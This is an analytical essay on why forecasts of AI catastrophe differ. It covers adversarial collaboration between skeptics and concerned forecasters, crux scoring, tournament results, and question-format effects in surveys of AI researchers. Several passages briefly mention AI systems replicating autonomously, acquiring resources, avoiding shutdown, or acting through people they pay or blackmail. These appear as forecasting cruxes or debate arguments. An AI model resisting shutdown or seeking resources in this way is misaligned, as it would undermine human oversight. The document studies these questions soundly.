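In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) describe the work as exploring "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Their earlier report had a more hopeful subtitle, which included the phrase "potential and pitfalls".

### Whether the groups understood each other

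Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: that the groups hadn't understood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that their worldviews differed in ways that went beyond AI.

The project ended with a survey to check understanding, in which participants gave the three best arguments on each side. For the skeptical side, the concerned participants wrote that extinction would need many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics had listed all three. For the concerned side, the skeptics named the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful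 to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group had listed these too.

The match was not perfect. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, and that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case left it out. The omission matters because that claim is the reverse of the skeptics' own main argument. The skeptics also put more weight than the concerned group did on the precautionary argument that people should prepare for a very bad outcome even if it is unlikely.

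Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants felt the other side had misunderstood them. The researchers call their evidence against poor understanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and a person can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Still, people who thought they were discussing different events would be unlikely to have produced such similar lists.

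### What would change their minds

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030, learning what happened by 2030 should reduce their disagreement. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe after a "no" from those answers.

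They then scored each crux by its value of information, which measures how far one person expects the answer to move their own forecast. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. The calculation starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a new probability p and an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the improvement in score that a forecaster should expect from using p instead of q, if p is right. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The researchers preferred a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is:

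Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if yes), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if no), P(U))

In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux a 35% chance. If the crux happens, her forecast will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%, for her views to be consistent. With logarithms in base ten, the divergence is 0.0080 if the crux happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 2% as much.

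Alice's crux would have been one of the better ones for the concerned group. Their best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. It was worth 2.4% of an oracle to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic. The skeptics' best question, worth 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves, probably because they assumed such people would only change their minds for good reasons.

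Value of discrimination applies the same idea to two people and measures how much closer the answer to a question should bring them. A question whose answer should bring them closer is a convergent crux. Of the cruxes that resolve by 2030, the strongest was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A version of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next best question came first for seven pairs.

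Rosenberg and colleagues work through the case of the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the evaluator finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

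Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the researchers combine their two estimates. They convert each into odds, take the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and convert the result back into a probability, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The report, however, gives a gap of 21.48 points and a fall of 5.35%.

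The difference arises because the researchers measured disagreement by KL divergence, not in percentage points. The sum of Blake's divergence from Yael and Yael's from Blake is 0.493 before the answer, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 0.466, a fall of 5.3%, which matches the report's percentage apart from rounding. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives the published 21.48. The percentage is therefore sound on the researchers' own measure. In percentage points, the expected fall is only about 1.0, or a little under 5%, so nearly all of the gap remains on either measure.

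The answer would bring Blake and Yael closer together only if no evaluator found the abilities, which would reassure Yael. A positive finding would push them further apart, because Yael's forecast would rise by much more than Blake's. The gap is expected to shrink only if their estimates are combined. At Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to lower their probability on average.

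Evidence from before 2030 could still be important despite low scores like these. A skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, so anyone that confident will expect to learn little from any question. The median skeptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance, but would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%. A positive finding would cut the log-odds gap between the medians from 2.5 to 1.5, far more than the skeptics expect.

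The researchers tested cruxes one at a time, and several surprises together might change people's forecasts much more. We also can't rule out that participants pictured different events when they read the same crux, or that some cruxes were badly worded. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions. The project produced 75.

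Some of the conditional forecasts were also unstable. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Given ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. With an hour and a nearly identical question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any disasters. Individual answers in the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%. This is a reason to distrust small differences between cruxes, though the main forecasts were much more stable over the two months.

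Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the pre-2030 events they asked about don't explain most of the disagreement. The groups did disagree about some of these events. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, while the median skeptic gave 10%. But the groups' medians were similar, at 65% and 70%, on whether an AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Learning the answer to either question would have done little to reduce the disagreement about catastrophe. Learning that the testing requirement had passed would not have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe.

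### Longer-term expectations and worldviews

Both the skeptics and the concerned participants thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Debating the date of "AGI" would therefore not have addressed what divided the two groups.

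The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The groups also differed on a question that World Bank figures would settle, which was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The concerned participants gave this probabilities from 15% to 75%, and the skeptics from 0.1% to 11.2%.

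The skeptics thought the last few per cent of tasks might need humans for a long time, as the last difficulties in driving have for self-driving cars. They expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones and thought a dangerous AI would need robots. The concerned group replied that AI could act through computers or through people it paid or blackmailed, and that AI able to do research would soon speed up its own development.

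Their other main dispute was about goals. The skeptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals and that few of them would call for killing everyone. Gus, a skeptic, thought a new form of intelligence might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. The concerned thought the specific goal mattered much less, since nearly any ambitious goal would make an AI compete with humans for resources. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill every human and how well society would respond to warnings.

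Rosenberg and colleagues report substantial evidence that the groups' forecasts are closer when questions cover longer periods and a wider range of bad outcomes. They therefore think different long-term expectations are an important part of the explanation. They listed what divides the groups by reading participants' reasoning, which can show what people argued about but not how much each argument contributes to the gap.

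Many of these arguments rested on different habits of reasoning. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. Given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived, the concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

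One concerned participant, Teshi, described the contrast as "default-success" against "default-failure". A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. Four steps with a 20% chance each give a 0.16% chance of extinction. Someone concerned lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Three steps with a 90% chance each give a 73% chance of survival, or a 27% chance of extinction. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to the two groups' medians, and neither person has assumed anything very odd about a single step. The estimate depends heavily on which list a forecaster starts with and on whether the steps are independent.

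The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned gave them more weight. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One said it was only if the concerned also trusted such arguments on other subjects; otherwise they might be making an exception for a conclusion they favoured. Another thought the concerned had to rely on such arguments, because people who predict a break with history must explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to the past. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

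The study doesn't show which of these readers is right, because participants discussed only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues say that a detailed analysis of worldviews was beyond their scope, and they would like to know whether the same people would divide in the same way over other subjects. The evidence supports little more than their conclusion that the groups "seem to have" deeper disagreements. But differences in method still produce differences in belief. Both groups could understand "extinction by 2100" well and still disagree about whether history or theory is the better guide to how likely it is.

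### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Thirty-eight of the XPT's questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' probabilities with what happened. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

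| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Measured in odds, the experts' average forecast was about three times the superforecasters'. The questions used published scores and a gold-medal standard, so a vague term such as "AGI" cannot explain these gaps. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

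The results are only weak evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. All four questions depended on the speed of progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. More directly, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk, so the best forecasters were about as worried about existential risks as the worst.

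The adversarial collaboration gives a reason for this. Skeptics could expect rapid progress in coding, and powerful AI before 2100, without expecting a catastrophe. A skeptic surprised by the Olympiad result could accept that AI was improving faster than expected and still think it would have harmless goals, or that killing everyone would remain too hard.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, along with most of the cruxes. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which leaves the meaning of "AGI" to him. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, a tenfold difference in odds. The results will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. Most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change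 well over many decades.

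## The view that the form of the question makes the answer

The skeptics and the concerned spent weeks on a single probability. Researchers who take ESPAI spend about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans. On the third view of the spread, many such people have no settled probability in mind and form one when asked, using details of the question such as its scale, dates or examples. Their answers can therefore differ widely even when they understand the question alike and hold no opposing beliefs.

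There is good reason to doubt that people hold consistent probabilities. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) calls the evidence "overwhelming" that people break basic rules of probability when they judge which event is more likely. People also attach very different numbers to the same words. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%. That is five times the median estimate of the XPT's AI experts and about 40 times that of its superforecasters.

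Very small probabilities are especially hard to judge, since few people have any practice with them. titotal's blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Probably no one can feel the difference between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, though it is the same hundredfold difference as between 0.1% and 10%.

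### Naming years or naming probabilities

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of two question formats for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that it would arrive by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. In all, 1,714 people answered the question.

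Three answers don't amount to a full forecast, so Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that give the probability of arrival by each date, starting at zero and rising towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. With two adjustable numbers and three answers, the curve usually passes close to the answers without hitting all of them. The simplest member of the family is

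P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ)

where t is the number of years from now and θ is the average waiting time. Take someone whose views follow this curve with θ = 25. In the fixed-probabilities format, this person would answer about 3, 17 and 58 years. In the fixed-years format, the answers would be 33%, 55% and 86%. Both sets of answers lead back to the same curve, so the format makes no difference for a perfectly consistent respondent.

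The researchers then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If one person's curve is at 80% in 2047 and another's is at 20%, their average reaches 50% in 2047, although neither would have named that year. The result of the 2023 survey, with both formats combined, was also 2047.

Most of the gap between the formats probably comes from the answers rather than the curve-fitting. The fitting can certainly distort some individual forecasts. A respondent who gives HLMI only a 20% chance within 50 years may think that it will probably never arrive, but a gamma curve must eventually approach 100%, so the fit produces a date in the distant future. The group's 50% point, 34 years, is less exposed to this problem because it lies between 20 and 50 years, two dates for which people had stated probabilities directly.

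Doubling the waiting time makes a moderate difference in probability. If both halves of the sample had curves of the simple shape above, a 50% point of 17 years would mean a 56% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and a 50% point of 34 years would mean a 33% chance, a log-odds gap of 0.4. One plausible reason for the gap is that asking for the year of a 90% chance encourages people to assume that HLMI is coming, while a list of dates that runs to 50 years makes a long wait seem normal.

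The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is not peculiar to one sample. But events also affected the answers. Among people who named years, forecasts for HLMI moved significantly earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered during their time in it, and extrapolating. The median projection was 19 years. The answers would be unlikely to show this much regularity if respondents had no view of AI and were making up numbers.

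There is some evidence about which format works better. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the rouble's exchange rate against the dollar. Participants gave either probabilities for fixed ranges of values or the values that matched fixed probabilities. The correlation between people's accuracy in one survey and their accuracy in a later one was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. However, some participants misunderstood the fixed-probabilities format and gave values that fell when they should have risen.

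These results favour the format that produced the 17 years, but only as a way to identify good forecasters. A format could rank people reliably and still push everyone's dates too early. Forecasters can also learn from a long record of exchange rates, but they have no such record for HLMI.

### "1 in X"

A much larger effect appeared in a survey that accompanied the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about some of the risks the tournament covered. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

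The institute then tried another method on the same pool of people. It showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It asked them to estimate each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

| Graduates' median for extinction by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", after the examples | Factor |
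|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For AI, the log-odds gap between the two methods is 5.8, compared with 2.3 between the skeptics and the concerned after eight weeks of argument. The graduates' answers differed by only two percentage points, so the result matters most to anyone who compares small probabilities by their ratios.

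The change is hard to explain by different beliefs or different events, since the answers came from one pool of people and both versions asked about extinction by 2100. But the institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples shown beforehand, and the examples may account for most of the change. Both medians are slightly lower than the chance of a newborn becoming president. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown.

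The same suspicion applies to the percentages. A scale from 0 to 100 makes 1% or 2% look very small, so a graduate who thinks extinction highly unlikely may well go no lower. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million can count as the graduates' true belief. The comparison between the risks, however, stayed much the same. With both methods, the median for extinction from any cause was two to two and a half times the median for extinction from AI. This fits a suggestion in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* that comparative judgments may be robust because small disturbances often leave them unchanged.

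Examples of rare events can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the estimate to one in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was about one in 50,000. This was one person and one question, and Karger said nobody yet knew whether such examples help on average.

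*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that the "1 in X" form can mislead readers, who may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests presenting the same risk in several formats. This advice is about reading probabilities, but people could make the same mistake when giving their own.

As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the method on superforecasters or experts. In 2025 Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, wrote in the AI Impacts document that to her knowledge researchers had observed the effect only once. Experts and superforecasters would probably change their answers less than the graduates did, since many of them have already thought about these risks and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. But even a hundredth of the effect on the graduates would be a factor of 6,000.

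### Changing the words but not the scale

ESPAI tests how wording affects AI researchers' answers. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of HLMI, in which one of five possible outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

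| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run effects, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

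These answers are far steadier than the graduates'. The medians differ by at most a factor of two, a log-odds gap of 0.3. In another experiment in the survey, Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to the definition of AI safety research that half of the respondents saw. The example made no difference to how highly respondents thought society should prioritise the research.

All the extinction questions used percentages, though. The answers stayed similar when the wording changed, but this doesn't show whether a different scale would change them. A researcher who uses 5% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about" could give that answer to every version.

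The 10% median for the question about control is also inconsistent with the median for the broad question, which was half as high. Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since someone could also use a fully controlled AI to kill everybody. The question about control therefore describes a narrower event, and random assignment made the groups comparable, so its median should be no higher than the broad question's. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with about 150 people per question.

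The doubling exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median was 10% in the group where 51% of respondents said 10% or more, but fell to the next popular answer, 5%, in the group where 47% did. A gap of only four percentage points would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The result was repeated in 2022, which makes chance less likely, but those samples were small. Round numbers can also hide changes, as when the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023 while the median stayed at 5%.

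Even equal answers to the broad and narrow questions would need explaining, unless respondents thought loss of control was practically the only danger. Respondents did take account of the deadline, since fewer answered 10% or more when the question covered only the next 100 years, as is logical. That six-point difference is less likely to be due to chance.

### Why a narrower event can seem more likely

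Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is its share of the total:

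P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that "AI causes extinction" has a support of 1 and its alternative has a support of 19. The judged probability is then 1/20, or 5%. If a respondent reads the words "inability to control" and recalls specific arguments and stories, support for the narrower description might be 2. With the alternative still at 19, the judged probability is 2/21, or 9.5%.

The theory's main prediction concerns "unpacking", or dividing a description into its parts. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

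s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Mentioning the parts of an event can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, which raises their estimate of the event's probability. Mentioning the parts of the alternative lowers it. A question that listed several ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI should produce lower estimates of extinction. Tversky and Koehler also found that the probabilities people give the parts add up to more than the probability they give the whole, but that the difference is smaller when people judge frequencies.

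Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. In an experiment with 32 men who had planned searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways a fictional person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person had left. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) calls the effect robust and also found it in people's estimates of the carbon emissions of travel.

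Support theory fits ESPAI only loosely, because the survey never divided the broad question into all its parts. It asked one group about the whole and another about a single part. The inequalities allow but don't require a part to have more support than the whole. A proper test would add a version of the broad question that listed loss of control, misuse and every other route. If support theory is right, this version should produce higher answers than the broad question, although both describe the same event.

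Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates either. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that naming typical examples had no effect on the judged probability, while naming atypical ones lowered it. They suggest that people already interpret a category through its typical members. If AI researchers hear "AI causes extinction" and think of AI escaping human control, naming that route should not change their estimates, and the broad and narrow questions should get about the same answers. The figures of 47% and 51% are close enough to fit this explanation. A few respondents may also have taken the control question to ask how likely extinction would be if humans did lose control, which would be a case of question mismatch.

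### Whether 5% can mean one in a million

The graduates' answers raise the possibility that an AI researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance in ESPAI thinks it far less likely but lacks a feel for small numbers. In AI Impacts' document, Grace considers this unlikely to be a big issue and gives several reasons.

Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would put 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would put 5%. Many other respondents gave 10% or 50%, and those are unlikely to be attempts to write a tiny number either. If more thought led people to the lower figures, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines should give lower probabilities than the rest. But their answers were similar or somewhat higher. Grace adds that even if the "1 in X" effect were real and widespread, we still wouldn't know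 whether the lower answers were more reliable.

The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% before it became 1 in 15 million. If the smaller number was their real guess, people who think the risk is tiny do write 5%. Otherwise, they may have had no real guess at all, in which case rounding doesn't explain their answers. AI researchers have more mathematical training than most graduates, but nobody has tested whether it helps here, and Grace's argument would have to depend on it.

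The high answers are better evidence than the low ones. On the broader question, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%. If everyone else really meant zero, the mean would still be at least 3.8% (0.38 × 10%), compared with the reported 9%, but the median would drop to zero. The claim that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk therefore depends heavily on what people mean by small percentages, much more than the claim that a large minority sees a substantial risk. The second claim does still assume that those who wrote 10% or more meant it.

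The comparison with people who have thought more about the subject is suggestive, but people who find AI alarming are more likely to think about it. They have also probably seen other people's estimates, which are usually in percentages. Researchers who had thought about the matter little or very little also gave a median of 5%. Grace mainly uses this result to argue that worried enthusiasts didn't drive the overall figure, and it does count against that idea. But it is also what one would expect if people simply give 5% when they have no settled view.

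Grace is probably right that most of these researchers don't secretly believe the risk is one in a million, but that doesn't mean they believe it is 5%. An experiment could help clarify what they believe by giving half of the next ESPAI sample the "1 in X" question, with examples ranging from common events to very rare ones.

Such an experiment should include superforecasters, because a format can explain a gap between two groups only if it affects them differently. In the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters all answered in percentages, and their median forecasts for extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38%. If the "1 in X" format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of eight and didn't change the superforecasters' answers, the gap would disappear. If it lowered both groups' answers by a factor of a thousand, the gap in log-odds would stay almost exactly the same.

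## Tasks against occupations: the gap of more than sixty years in surveys of AI researchers

Asking in ESPAI when machines could do every job (FAOL) instead of every task (HLMI) moves the forecasts by more than sixty years, although the two milestones look like nearly the same event. By comparison, rewording the survey's extinction questions changed the median answer by at most a factor of two.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces both questions. They differ in more than the choice between "task" and "occupation".

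| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Central wording | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", at a lower cost and a higher standard than people |
| Work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Ability or adoption | Ability | Ability |
| Stated assumption | Science continues without major disruption | None |
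| Earlier questions in the same block | None about particular jobs | When machines could do four named jobs, and which job would be among the last |
| Dates shown to people who gave probabilities | 10, 20 and 40 years ahead | 10, 20 and 50 years ahead |

Reaching HLMI seems to imply reaching FAOL. A surgeon's job consists of examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating, and many smaller tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and the same goes for any other job. The FAOL definition also refers to an occupation as "the task". The reverse is less clear, because people also do things that belong to no occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it if combining the tasks takes extra work.

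### The dates in three surveys

| Survey | Answers (HLMI / FAOL) | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 years |
| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2136 in their text and 2138 in their table of results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the original report on that survey, put FAOL 122 years away, which implies 2138. The 2016 sample sizes also include some answers that the researchers would later have removed as invalid.

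The FAOL dates vary more between surveys than the HLMI dates, partly because fewer people answered the question, but the gap was large in every survey. In 2016 the wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI, and in 2023 it was 3.9 times as long (93 years compared with 24).

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog that the results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared there by mid-April 2026.

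### How averaging changes the gap

The published dates come from the mean of everyone's fitted curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data with other methods and found that the choice between the mean and the median matters a great deal. Suppose three people give an event a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of happening by some year. The median is 10%, but the third person's answer pulls the mean up to 35%.

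Many respondents gave confident forecasts for FAOL. Adamczewski found that for 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave it a very low probability and a minority gave it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The published forecast of an even chance of FAOL by 2116 therefore probably matches the views of few individual respondents. It is closer to an average of people who think FAOL will almost certainly have arrived by then and people who think it almost certainly won't have. HLMI forecasts also varied widely but never split so sharply.

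Adamczewski also published summaries of the raw answers, so we can compare the averaged curves with a typical respondent's answer. The medians below come only from people who named years, while the averaged curves combine answers to both question formats.

| | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, averaged curves | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 10% chance, median answer | 2028 | 2063 | 35 years |
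| 50% chance, averaged curves | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 50% chance, median answer | 2043 | 2093 | 50 years |

On the averaged curves, the gap is small for a 10% chance and very large for a 50% chance. The median answers are 35 years apart at 10%, 50 years apart at 50%, and also 50 years apart at 90% (2073 and 2123). The much-quoted figure of about seventy years therefore depends on the method of averaging, though the gap at 50% is several decades with both methods.

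Adamczewski would rather publish one forecast that gives both questions equal weight, partly because readers choose between the separate results. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, the earlier date, and one gave both. The combined forecast, using the median, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

A combined forecast prevents selective quotation, but it makes sense as a date only if both questions are about the same event, which is in doubt. If respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, but argues that researchers still need to combine such answers to produce useful results.

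### Whether the fitted curves create the gap

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting did not cause it. When both groups gave a probability for 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, a factor of 21 in the odds (a base-10 log-odds gap of 1.3). The means were 34.7% and 12.3%.

The answers for the most distant dates are even harder to reconcile. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years but FAOL only a 10% chance within 50, although the extra decade should have raised the probability. (The dates differ because AI Impacts kept a mistake from an earlier survey so that results would stay comparable.) The gap appears both among people who named years and among those who named probabilities, so the format effect doesn't explain it either.

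A few people who expect FAOL never to happen do not explain the gap either. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, which is why the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years among people who named years. Three such answers among roughly 390 people would be enough to produce that mean, but they would barely affect the median of 70 years.

The fitted curves affect how precise the 2116 date can be. Someone who gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and 10% within 50 has revealed little about when the chance will reach 50%. An exponential curve drawn through the 10% answer puts that point 329 years away. A Weibull curve, which has a second adjustable number and can match both answers, puts it 142 years away. Adamczewski found that several families of curves, including one that passes through all three of a person's answers, gave similar results for the whole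 group. That is reassuring about the average, but for more than half of the people who gave probabilities, the 50% date had to be extrapolated beyond the last date in the question.

### What people might mean by a task

Respondents may think of a task as a limited piece of work with a clear result, such as translating a page or folding a shirt. An occupation also involves noticing what needs doing, switching between tasks and taking responsibility for the outcome. If respondents don't count these as part of "every task", they are forecasting two different events, and the gap comes from how they understand the questions.

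On this explanation, even a single demanding job might get a later date than HLMI. The 2016 results include such a job.

| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Respondents who studied in Asia | Respondents who studied in North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 |

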